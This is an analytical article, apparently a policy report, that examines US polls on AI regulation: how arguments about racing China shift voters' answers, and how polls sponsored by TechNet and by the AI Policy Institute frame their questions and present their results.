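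Citing China seemed to change which voters favored speed. In December, when the reason given was China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to support rapid development. In May, the older group was much more likely than the younger one to put protecting the public ahead of innovation. So young voters' relative openness to innovation doesn't extend to the argument about racing China. Public First's older respondents also leaned slightly toward the frontier. American Compass found that only 31% of Generation Z, whose oldest members are in their late twenties, called winning the AI race important, compared with 54% of all Americans. An advertisement about China would probably do best with older people, who also vote at higher rates.

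People often mind losing something more than failing to gain it, so they might defend an existing lead more strongly than they would pursue a new one. This could matter in some comparisons, but it doesn't distinguish Public First's question from Change Research's 2026 question, because "letting" China take the lead and "ceding" the lead both imply that the United States is ahead. The AI Policy Institute's option of stopping every other country also assumed an American advantage, and it won easily.

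Respondents' own beliefs about the lead may matter more. In June 2026, 36% of adults told Pew Research Center that China was ahead in AI, and only 12% said the United States was. Someone who thinks China is already ahead sees no American lead to lose, so the warning about falling behind China in Change Research's 2026 question may have had little effect on them. Fewer people may have believed China was ahead in the spring of 2024, before the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was released in January 2025 and, as RAND notes, became the most downloaded app in America's main app stores. If so, the same warning would have implied a greater loss in 2024. To check this, pollsters would need to report the choice separately for people who think China is ahead and people who think the United States is, and none in the table does.

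"Rules" also differ from "responsible development" because rules bind companies, while responsible development could mean that companies restrain themselves. People who distrust the companies might be more willing to give up the lead for rules than for responsible development, and people who dislike regulation might be less willing. None of these pollsters varied only this phrase, so the polls can't show which effect is larger.

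The drawbacks attached to each option are a better explanation. Public First's safety option described a definite loss, with China in the lead, while its speed option had no drawback. Change Research's 2025 question attached a vaguer loss to one option and more AI risk to the other. POLITICO's question also gave each option a drawback, though China could develop AI faster and still be behind. In the AI Policy Institute and Fox News questions, as reported, the safety option had no drawback.

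Stating a drawback only for safety is not enough to produce a lead for speed. Quinnipiac's question did this, and 86% still supported independent standards, but the drawback was slower development and the question offered no competing option. Public First's question combined a loss to China with an attractive alternative that had no stated drawback. The polls don't show how much each of these two features contributed to the lead for speed. Change Research's April 2026 question could help separate them, since it mentioned a possible loss to China and a majority still chose rules, but the company has not published whether the other option had a stated drawback.

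A split-ballot experiment could separate these two explanations. A random half of the sample would see Public First's original question, and the other half would see it with "even if this means fewer safety tests" added to the frontier option. If responsible development led in the second half, the original question's failure to mention fewer safety tests would explain the reversal. If it still trailed, the prospect of a Chinese lead would be the more likely cause. The AI Policy Institute asked several questions with more than one framing in June 2026, so the organizations that run these polls could use this method.

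Until someone runs that experiment, a legislator should not assume that Change Research's 62% would stay that high after an advertisement about China. An opponent of a safety bill would tell voters that it helps China and leave out the risks of having no bill, much as Public First's question did. Voters who heard only that advertisement might divide as Public First's respondents did. If the bill's supporters answered with the dangers of weaker safeguards, voters would face a choice more like the one in Change Research's 2025 survey or the POLITICO poll, where safety was at least about as popular as competing with China.

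## A 2024 poll that asked the same question before and after mentioning China

From May 11 to 14, 2024, the Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates asked 2,000 registered voters about AI in an online survey, gave them a one-sided version of the argument about racing China, and then repeated its first question. The survey was for America's New Majority Project, a polling venture of Newt Gingrich, the Republican former Speaker of the House, and his company Gingrich360 was a partner. The project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* reports that voters favored limits on AI development over speed by 47 points before they considered China and by 17 points afterwards.

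The sponsor, America's New Majority Project, seems to have had some sympathy with the race argument, since its summary of the survey warns that limiting AI development may allow China to become the world leader. The project therefore had a reason to publicize the shift, but it also reported that most voters with an opinion still wanted limits.

### The four questions

The pollsters first asked whether voters preferred policies "that allow Americans to develop AI technology as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. Sixty-six percent preferred limits, 19% preferred speed, and 15% didn't know.

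Respondents then read that if America slowed its AI development, China and its ruling Communist Party might take the world lead. The pollsters asked which was the greater risk to the safety of the American people. Forty-three percent said China becoming the leader, 36% said rapid development in the United States, and 22% didn't know.

A third question asked how much voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements to limit AI. Most (74%) had no trust, 14% had some and 4% had a great deal.

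Finally, the pollsters repeated the first question with the word "Now" in front of it. This time 50% chose limits, 33% chose speed and 17% didn't know.

The two questions in the middle probably had different effects. The one about risk introduced the race argument without attributing it to anyone or mentioning that it is disputed. The one about trust made an agreement between the two countries to slow down seem less realistic. A voter who might have wanted such an agreement, but has just said that China would break it, will probably think of limits as something America would do alone. Because everyone answered both questions, the survey can't show how much each contributed.

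43% of voters called Chinese leadership the greater risk, but only 33% chose speed afterwards. So at least 10% of all voters saw China as the greater risk and still didn't choose speed.

"Limits on development" also differ somewhat from safety rules. A requirement to test AI systems before release could still let companies develop them as fast as they liked. The question didn't give a reason for the limits, so voters had no stated benefit to weigh against the danger from China. Support for a specific safety rule might have fallen less.

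### A net change of 14 points

According to the slides, 14% of Americans "changed their opinion in favor of rapid AI development". That figure is the share of voters who favored speed the second time they were asked, 33%, minus the share who favored it the first time, 19%. It is therefore a net change, equal to the share who switched to speed minus the share who switched away from it.

Different combinations of voters switching to and from speed could produce the same 14-point increase. Perhaps 14% of voters switched to speed and nobody left it, or perhaps 20% switched to it and 6% left. At the extreme, all of the original 19% could have left and a different 33% could have switched to it. The share who switched to speed was therefore between 14% and 33%. To narrow this range, the project would have to publish how the people who gave each answer the first time responded the second time.

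Support for limits fell by 16 points, support for speed rose by 14, and the share who didn't know rose by 2. The lead for limits fell by 30 points, which combines the loss for limits and the gain for speed.

The 14-point change is too large to be explained by sampling error. The project's stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is the textbook figure for 2,000 people and doesn't account for weighting. The margin on the change depends on how many people switched in each direction. The textbook formula gives about 1.5 points if everyone who switched had moved toward speed, and about 3 points if as many people as possible had switched in both directions.

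### Which voters moved

| Group | Speed, before and after (%) | Limits, before and after (%) | Lead for limits, before and after | China the greater risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19 → 33 | 66 → 50 | 47 → 17 | 43 |
| Republicans | 19 → 35 | 66 → 50 | 47 → 15 | 47 |
| Democrats | 24 → 36 | 64 → 50 | 40 → 14 | 37 |
| Independents | 14 → 26 | 67 → 51 | 53 → 25 | 45 |
| Generation Z | 34 → 35 | 55 → 53 | 21 → 18 | 23 |
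| Millennials | 25 → 33 | 60 → 50 | 35 → 17 | 41 |
| Generation X | 16 → 36 | 65 → 46 | 49 → 10 | 44 |
| Baby boomers and older | 14 → 30 | 73 → 52 | 59 → 22 | 49 |

Support for speed rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. The 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, and support ended up almost equal in the two parties. Democrats had started slightly more favorable to speed than Republicans, the reverse of what Gallup found a year later when it asked about safety rules.

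Age made much more difference. Generation Z began as the group most favorable to speed and hardly changed its view. Among Generation X, support for speed more than doubled and the lead for limits shrank by 39 points. When asked again, Generation Z was the only age group in which more than 52% wanted limits. The survey included at most about 300 members of Generation Z, so their figures have a margin of error of nearly 6 points, but their small change still stands out.

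The likely reason is that young voters found China less threatening. Only 23% of Generation Z called Chinese leadership the greater risk, and about half trusted the Chinese Communist Party at least somewhat to keep an agreement. Among baby boomers and older voters, 89% did not trust it at all. This age difference fits the Fox News and Public First results, in which older people were more receptive to an argument about China. This poll is stronger evidence than either, because the same people answered before and after considering the argument.

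Support for speed also rose more among likely voters (from 19% to 34%) than among less likely voters (from 20% to 24%). Older people vote more often, so this gap may reflect the same age difference.

### What else could have caused the change

The survey had no control group, a randomly chosen set of respondents who would answer the first question twice without hearing about China in between. Some people might have changed their answers anyway because they thought harder the second time, became bored, or assumed that a pollster who repeats a question wants a new answer.

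Boredom probably explains little of the change. If everyone had answered carefully the first time and a fifth of respondents had picked one of the three answers at random the second time, the share choosing speed would have risen about 3 points, but the share answering "don't know" would have risen almost 4, twice its actual increase.

It is harder to rule out that some people changed their answers to please the pollsters. After two questions about the dangers of the Chinese Communist Party, most people could work out which answer the pollsters might be hoping for. Generation Z's steadiness counts somewhat against this explanation, since young people could presumably guess the aim as well as anyone, though they may have been less inclined to go along with it. There was also pressure not to change, because people like to appear consistent and may have repeated an answer they no longer fully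 believed.

Voters also saw no reply from supporters of safety rules. But they read only one sentence from opponents, who would repeat their advertisement for weeks in a real campaign, so the survey could also understate the effect of a well-funded campaign.

The pollsters also didn't contact respondents again, so the change may have lasted for months or only a few hours. The same limit applies to the before-and-after question in a poll for TechNet, a trade association of technology companies. Questions that name China and are asked only once, such as Change Research's, avoid the problem of repetition but don't show how much mentioning China changed people's answers.

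Mentioning China might shift answers less now. Favorable views of China rose 19 points in Gallup's polling between 2023 and 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favors a more restrained foreign policy. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, 53% favored improving relations and cooperating with China, and 44% favored limiting its power. If distrust of China drove the 2024 shift, a repeat of the poll should show a smaller one, although most Americans still view China negatively.

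### An experiment on arms-race arguments in 2018

Random assignment solves the control-group problem. It works like a split-ballot experiment, except that the groups read different texts before answering the same question.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to test arguments about competition with China. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded their work. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and supplied weights to make the sample representative, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

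All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. A second group read a "nationalism" text, which described military and technology leaders calling for more investment to stay ahead and a leaked National Security Council memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. A third group read that racing could cause catastrophic accidents, along with a warning from Elon Musk about a third world war. The last group read about the same dangers, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of the world.

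All four groups then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages. Its examples of cooperation included common safety standards. The table gives the weighted results from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

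| Text | People | Agree: invest more (%) | Disagree: invest more (%) | Agree: cooperate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49 | 14 | 49 |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48 | 17 | 46 |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46 | 20 | 50 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50 | 13 | 51 |

The nationalism text, which is closest to the race argument, did not measurably increase support for military investment. Agreement was about 2 points lower than in the control group, with a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference. The text could still have raised agreement by a few points, but an effect as large as 14 points is very unlikely.

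Only the text about war had a clear effect. The report's chapter on the experiment, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, says that this text decreased agreement with military investment by 27%, though the share who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points. The 27% appears to be a relative change in the average score, on a scale from 2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement. If people who didn't know are assigned the overall average, the score is about 0.613 in the control group and 0.446 in the group that read about war, which is 27% lower. Most of the change came from fewer people agreeing strongly and more people disagreeing.

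Many respondents supported both investment and cooperation. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between the two answers, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. Among those who read about the risk of war, the correlation was still weak, at −0.12. Change Research similarly found in 2025 that many voters wanted both strict rules and an American lead.

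The experiment and the 2024 survey measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation, not about limits on AI companies. Even their control group had read about an arms race with China. If a brief mention of China is enough to change people's minds, it would have affected all four groups equally, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. The interviews also took place more than four years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most Americans.

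Other research shows that a one-sided message can weaken support for AI regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a randomized experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. So at least part of the shift in the 2024 survey was plausibly a real response to the argument, though environmental benefits are a very different subject from China.

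### Safety against innovation in a randomized comparison

A more recent experiment tested whether Americans want regulation to favor safety or innovation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 American adults. The survey company Dynata recruited them from its online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

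Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. It also specified whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. A computer combined these features at random. Unlike the voters in the 2024 survey, respondents read about both the benefits and the risks of AI in each area before comparing proposals about it.

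Among Americans, a safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 16.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Having technology firms write the rules lowered it by 2.8 points. Whether the rules were national or international made no detectable difference.

The 16.8-point effect looks small beside the leads in earlier polls, partly because of how the experiment worked. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining 57%, Americans must have chosen the safety proposal over the innovation proposal about 65% of the time to produce the overall effect. That is a share of choices, not of people, since someone who cared about safety might still have picked an innovation proposal for its other features.

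A 30-point lead is still well below the 61 points by which protecting the public beat innovation in Fox News's May 2026 poll. The wording may explain some of the difference, because both proposals in the experiment were forms of regulation and neither involved reckless speed or the loss of existing protections. The lower figure may be a fairer estimate of how Americans weigh the two goals when both sound reasonable. Inattentive answers may also have contributed, because 43% of the American respondents failed a check of whether they had read a question to the end, but excluding them made little difference to the results.

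Lundgren and Tallberg never mentioned falling behind China, so their experiment doesn't test the race argument directly. The warfare comparisons come closest, because respondents read that AI could bring advantages on the battlefield. Across the seven countries, the preference for safety was slightly stronger in these comparisons (13.7 points) than in those about the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8). It should have been weaker if rivalry made people give up safety. But the introduction to the warfare questions also mentioned arms races and weapons operating with little human oversight, which may have made safety seem more urgent.

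The preference for safety was weaker in the United States than in Britain (22.2 points) or Germany (21.0), but much stronger than in India (3.0) or China (1.3). The Chinese figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Left-right ideology made little difference across the seven countries. The study measured ideology with questions about incomes, ownership of business and the role of government, so this result doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats agree.

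### The missing test

Pollsters do not appear to have published a split-ballot test of the race argument in 2025 or 2026, though one would add little to the cost of a poll. McLaughlin & Associates could have run one in 2024 by asking a random half of its 2,000 respondents about China before the question on speed and limits, and the other half after it. The margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about 4 points, small enough to detect a 14-point effect.

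A fuller test would ask four groups about a specific rule, such as a requirement to test powerful AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. The control group would first read a neutral text about AI. The second group would read the argument about racing China, the third would read the case for the rule, and the fourth would read both arguments in random order. Everyone would then say whether they supported the rule, and would be asked only once.

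Comparing the race-argument group with the control group would show the effect of an unanswered advertisement. Comparing the group that read both arguments with the control group would show the effect in a contested campaign, which most legislators would face. The researchers should also ask at the end whether respondents believe the rule would slow American companies down, which would help separate people who accept a slowdown from people who doubt there would be one.

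The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. Each group needs about 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, where p is the typical level of support. With support near 50%, a 14-point effect requires about 200 people per group. A 5-point effect, which could still decide a close race, requires about 1,570 per group, or nearly 6,300 across four groups. Allowing for weighting raises the total further.

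The researchers would interview the same people again a few weeks later, without repeating the texts. If the groups still differed, the race argument's effect on opinions could last until an election. If the difference had disappeared, opponents of a safety rule would need to keep advertising until the vote.

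## An industry poll and a safety group's poll compared

In November 2025, 75% of registered voters in a poll for the trade association TechNet chose a single national policy on AI. In June 2026, only 16% of likely voters in an AI Policy Institute poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Both figures can be accurate because the polls offered different answer choices. They seem to conflict because TechNet wants a national policy that overrides state laws. Each sponsor published its full questionnaire, so readers can check the headlines against the wording.

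### The sponsors and what they want

TechNet lobbies for technology companies. Its *Member Announcements* include OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI, and its *Our Story* advertises a "50-state advocacy program" alongside federal lobbying. In its January 2026 policy agenda, TechNet calls for federal preemption of state AI laws, opposes any "shutdown" requirements and considers it premature to require independent audits. It supports a well-funded federal office for AI testing and standards, provided the office has no regulatory power. TechNet called President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws "an important step".

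The AI Policy Institute is a nonprofit that wants stricter rules for the most powerful AI systems. In a fundraising appeal, it reported receiving about $2.3 million over 12 months, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy that supports work on AI risk. The appeal describes polling as a way to show elected officials what voters prefer and to help "align political incentives". The institute's executive director, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, which the institute describes as a separate "advocacy and lobbying non-profit". After the institute polled battleground districts in January 2026, a network official cited voters' concerns as the reason "we need AI legislation now", according to the institute's *New Polling*.

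Both sponsors therefore stood to benefit from favorable results before the questions were written. The table compares the questions in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Subject | TechNet, November 2025 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI | 55% optimistic about its effect on their own lives | 56% more concerned than excited about its growth |
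| Foreign rivals | 69% concerned that adversaries like China could be winning | 71% put keeping AI from enemies and preserving America's advantage first; 17% put developers' freedom first |
| State rules | 75% one national policy; 25% fifty state policies | 50% let states act until Congress does; 20% let states set their own rules; 16% bar states |
| Who should be in charge | 49% Congress; 17% the president; 14% someone else | 62% government-led standards; 24% company-led standards |
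| Effect of conflicting state laws on startups | 67% concerned | Not asked |
| Safety standards or no regulation | Not asked | 78% standards; 8% no regulation |

The last two rows show how a sponsor can influence a poll simply by choosing its subject. TechNet didn't ask whether AI companies should have to follow safety rules, and the AI Policy Institute didn't ask whether fifty sets of rules would be a burden. The answers about people's feelings are compatible, because someone can expect a chatbot to be useful and still worry about where the technology is going.

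### TechNet's questions

The polling company Morning Consult interviewed 1,978 registered voters online for TechNet from November 22 to 24, 2025. Asked which they would prefer, "even if neither is exactly right", 71% of the voters chose "a single national development policy" on AI and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies".

Respondents couldn't answer "don't know" to this question. Nearly all of the survey's other questions about AI policy offered that answer, and between 14% and 22% of respondents chose it. If a fifth had chosen it here and the rest had divided as before, the result would have been 57% to 23%, which is still a large lead but a less striking one.

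The question also left out what the national policy would contain. Someone who wanted Congress to impose strict safety tests would choose the national policy, and so would someone who wanted Congress to stop California from imposing them. And the question didn't mention that a national policy might cancel existing state laws.

Even the 71% came after some prompting. Respondents had just answered four questions about international competition, including which country leads the AI race and how concerning it would be if adversaries like China were winning. They then answered 12 more items before Morning Consult repeated the question about national and state policies. Nine of the 12 gave only arguments for a national standard or against state laws. Four mentioned China, adversaries or foreign nations. Only one made the case for state action, in a single sentence saying that federal regulation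 is too slow and states should lead.

The second time, 75% chose the national policy, up 4 points. Support had risen about as much in June 2025, when Morning Consult asked 2,065 voters many of the same questions, with nine items between the two policy questions. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) reports that support rose from 71% to 76% in June. The November survey added statements about national security threats and foreign competition, but support rose no more than it had in June. The 2024 McLaughlin survey, by contrast, recorded a 14-point shift toward faster development after only two questions about China. TechNet's arguments may have been less persuasive, or most of the people open to them may already have chosen the national policy.

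The November survey included a split-ballot experiment. Half of the respondents read that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and the other half read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". About 17% disagreed with the first version and 23% with the second, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Naming real states seems to have made some people more willing to let them regulate, so the main question, which referred to "50 individual states" without naming any, may have slightly increased support for the national option.

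### How TechNet presented the results

TechNet announced in a press release that 68% of voters didn't want state and local authorities to "set security standards" for AI. The voters were responding to a statement that these authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards". Dropping "national" changes the meaning considerably. Most people would leave national security to the federal government, but a state can require a company to protect its AI systems from hackers without making national security policy. The statement also combined two claims and used an agree/disagree format, which tends to inflate support.

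A headline in the same release said that Americans prefer Congress to lead on AI policy, "Not Individual States or Other Entities". But the poll question offered only Congress, the president, "someone else" and "don't know", so respondents who preferred the states could not choose them directly. When Fox News listed more options in December, 24% of voters chose Congress, 26% chose state governments and 28% chose the technology industry.

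The November release from TechNet (2025) also gave the 75% figure without explaining that the question followed a series of arguments. TechNet had been more open about this in its June release, where it reported that 76% preferred a single policy "after hearing about options for regulating AI development". But it also reported that 69% believed state and local governments "do not have" the knowledge to identify vulnerabilities, when respondents had agreed only that these governments "may not have" it.

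### The AI Policy Institute's questions

Among the institute's questions that asked people to choose between two approaches, the largest lead was 78% to 8%, for "regulatory guardrails" over "no regulation". The guardrails would require companies to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and to prevent AI from evading human control. Under no regulation, companies would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. To choose no regulation, respondents had to turn down protection against bioweapons, and the question gave them no reason to do so, such as lower costs or faster progress.

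Mentioning a danger or a principle in a survey question can change the answers a great deal. Kaufman (2018), a paper on bias in survey questions, cites an experiment in which 85% of respondents would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

The institute's other questions offered alternatives closer to what the industry wants. Voluntary government review of new models drew 22%, compared with 65% for required review. Company-led safety standards drew 24%, compared with 62% for government-led ones. That 24% is about three times the share who chose no regulation at all. These results are a better guide to the debate in Congress than the 78%, and respondents still favored binding rules by more than two to one.

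Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for safety tests by government experts, in a question that included critics' warnings that such tests could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence. A bill requiring companies to run the tests themselves drew 71%, although that question also included warnings about slower innovation and government control. Who does the testing may explain part of the 12-point gap. In Gallup's 2025 survey, people were also less keen on government testers than on independent experts.

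The AI Policy Institute says it used split-sample experiments to compare some wordings. The toplines give separate sample sizes for two background questions that only some respondents answered, but not for these policy questions. If everyone answered every version, the earlier versions could have influenced answers to the later ones. Before choosing between guardrails and no regulation, respondents had read about bioweapons in two other questions and had read, as a statement of fact, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems.

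The institute's questionnaire was fairer than TechNet's in that eight of its questions gave an argument from each side before asking for an opinion.

### Data centers and other headlines

Support for banning local data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. The guardrails included worker retraining and other job protections as well as safety rules, so the drop doesn't measure the appeal of safety rules alone.

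The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports "majority support" for a data center with guardrails. That majority came from a question that offered only data centers with or without guardrails, so people who wanted no data center had to pick one of these or say they weren't sure. In the question that offered a ban as the alternative, 47% supported a data center with guardrails. The release also reports that 72% of Democrats would accept a data center with guardrails. When Democrats could choose a ban instead, they split 44% to 44%.

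In another headline, the institute says that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but in its own figures, 61% of Republicans support government-led standards and 49% support working with other countries on shared standards. The institute's errors are about as serious as TechNet's, and both sets of errors make the results look better for the poll's sponsor.

A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania is a useful comparison because it used a probability panel and asked a more general question. Between June 16 and July 19, 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% said too little and 8% too much. This supports the institute's finding that most people want more regulation.

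The Annenberg survey gives less support to the institute's claim that party differences are "negligible". In it, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, while the parties were only five points apart on the institute's question about guardrails. Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a government led by their own president, which would widen the gap in the Annenberg survey. Mentioning bioweapons could also have narrowed the gap in the institute's poll, since few people in either party want to leave that danger unaddressed.

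### China as a cost in the institute's poll

Only one of the institute's 35 questions presented falling behind China as a possible downside of safety rules. In that question, the institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards and told respondents that opponents worry such agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% of respondents supported cooperation, 26% opposed it and 19% were unsure. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it.

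This was the lowest support for any safety measure that the institute tested on its own, apart from outright bans. China may not be the only reason, because opponents' arguments also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, and some people may dislike any international agreement. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the 29-point lead is about 7 points, so the overall result is clear. The 16-point lead among Republicans has a margin of about 13 points, so the true lead could be very small.

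A question about federal safety reviews mentioned "foreign competitors" more briefly. Respondents were told that some leaders wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of those competitors, while some officials worried about national security risks from untested models. They favored reviews by 69% to 19%, and Republicans did by 62% to 23%. But they weren't told that reviews would let a competitor get ahead, and the pro-review option mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

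China also appeared in a question on export controls, as a reason for restrictions. Controls on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries drew 64% support and 16% opposition. The institute therefore provides good evidence that voters want oversight despite general warnings about slower innovation, but much less evidence on how they would respond to an opponent who says that a particular American safety law will help China.

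### How 75% and 16% can both be true

TechNet asked people to choose between one national policy and fifty state policies. The AI Policy Institute offered a third position, in which states may regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", and half of respondents chose it. Someone with this view would probably have picked the national policy in TechNet's poll, because they want Congress to act eventually. The institute's poll let them express that view without supporting a ban on state regulation in the meantime.

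The numbers fit this explanation well. In the safety group's poll, 50% would let states act until Congress does and 16% would bar them from acting, so 66% accept or want federal control. Another 20% would let states set their own rules. Excluding people who weren't sure, the split is 77% to 23%, close to TechNet's 75% to 25%. Annenberg found a similar split in February and March 2026, when it asked adults whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. In that poll, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure, which is 78% to 22% without the unsure group.

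All three polls suggest that, among people with an opinion, about three-quarters would rather have federal rules than a permanent system of separate state rules. Because the polls agree, TechNet's one-sided items are unlikely to have created this preference. Annenberg's result also shows how many people have no firm view, which TechNet's question hid.

The institute emphasized that 70% want states to keep some authority, a figure that combines the 50% in the middle with the 20% who favor state rules. TechNet could have combined the same 50% with the 16% and reported that two-thirds would accept federal control. Whether Congress has acted matters more than either headline suggests. The president's order targets state laws before Congress has passed a replacement, and only the 16% clearly support stopping states at that stage.

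Other sponsors have found strong opposition when they asked about blocking state laws. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has warned against preemption, found 3-to-1 opposition to a moratorium on state AI regulation in June 2025 (*New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*). The progressive group Demand Progress found that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, also reported opposition in 2025. Its chief executive said in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that the proposed ban would stop states from regulating AI "without putting any federal protections in place". People who oppose a ban without federal protections may still prefer one national policy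 to fifty separate state policies.

Even TechNet's members don't all use polls to argue for the same policy. In July 2026, Anthropic, a TechNet member, sponsored a poll in Massachusetts, where legislators were considering a bill that would require major AI developers to create safety frameworks. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75% of the state's voters supported the regulations, the same percentage TechNet could cite in support of a national policy.

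Neither questionnaire covers whether Congress should replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one, which may be its hardest choice. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, objects that a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The half of voters who would let states act until Congress does might not accept just any federal law. A pollster could find out by describing a state safety requirement and asking whether a federal law should be able to cancel it without imposing a similar one.

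### What research says about commissioned polls

Brookings' *From Hootie to Harry and Louise* explains that good survey researchers try to remove bias from their questions and samples, while a lobbying firm starts with a position to defend. Interest groups also tend to poll particular populations. The Tech Oversight Project, for instance, surveyed voters in California's 23rd district and Massachusetts's 3rd, which Obernolte and Trahan represent. Such polls can show legislators what their own voters think, but they provide little evidence of national opinion.

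*Covering Polls*, Africa Check's handbook for journalists, warns that a sponsor's views may also affect when it polls. TechNet polled a few weeks before the president signed his order on state laws. The AI Policy Institute polled while White House officials were considering a formal safety review for advanced models, and described that proposal in one of its questions.

Some commissioned polls test messages as much as they measure opinion. ITIF objects that Blue Rose Research measured how well its claims about AI and jobs moved voters toward Democratic candidates. TechNet's repeated question is a milder form of message testing. Message testing is a legitimate way to find out which arguments work, but answers given after people hear the arguments shouldn't be treated as what the public thought beforehand.

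Sponsors can also keep unhelpful results to themselves. Election polls give some idea of the bias in private polling, because they can be compared with the vote. Mitt Romney's internal polls in 2012 overstated his position by almost 5 points on average, according to Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*. Campaigns can add further bias by choosing which polls to share with reporters. TechNet and the AI Policy Institute published every question from the surveys discussed here, so they didn't hide individual results, but outsiders can't tell whether either has run surveys that it never released.

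Whoever sponsors it, a poll may also show more support for a new policy than a vote would. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes a study that compared estimated public support with the results of statewide ballot initiatives since 1958 and found that polls overestimated support for strongly liberal or conservative initiatives. One possible reason is that voters become more attached to existing arrangements when a change is about to happen. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides set out to test this explanation in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (2023). Mandatory safety standards and a single national policy would both be large changes, so they could lose support in a campaign.

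### The sponsors' defenses

The AI Policy Institute says its questions used "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items" and mostly paired each option with its strongest objection. This reasonably describes the questions that gave arguments from both sides, but not the choice between guardrails and no regulation, which gave no objection to the guardrails. The description is even less accurate for a statement that told respondents there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Agreement with that statement was 84%, but someone who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to look into it couldn't answer accurately.

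The institute's sample should also be treated with some caution because it came through Cint, a marketplace for opt-in survey respondents, some of whom may answer carelessly or lie about who they are. Pew Research Center tried to remove such people from a sample of 11,114 adults, also from a Cint marketplace, using trap questions, automated screening and matching with voter files. It found no easy fix (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which probably helped but may not have solved the problem. Random answers would usually pull a lopsided result such as 78% to 8% toward an even split, so they are unlikely to have created the lead.

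TechNet can point out that it hired an outside pollster, published the 71% alongside the 75%, and got almost the same results in June and November. It can also argue that people can support a national policy without opposing safety. Its chief executive, Linda Moore, said that a single policy would help "mitigate any potential risks", and when she welcomed the president's order, she said that states "will still play a vital role". These are fair points about the main question, but they don't justify the press release's changes to the wording.

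A sincere effort to be neutral doesn't prove that a survey is unbiased either. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies says it tried to make its survey "definitively unbiased" despite its opposition to preemption. Several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry, which suggests that the questions didn't openly push people toward regulation. But people who dislike AI may see bias in any even-handed question.

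### Checks a reader can make

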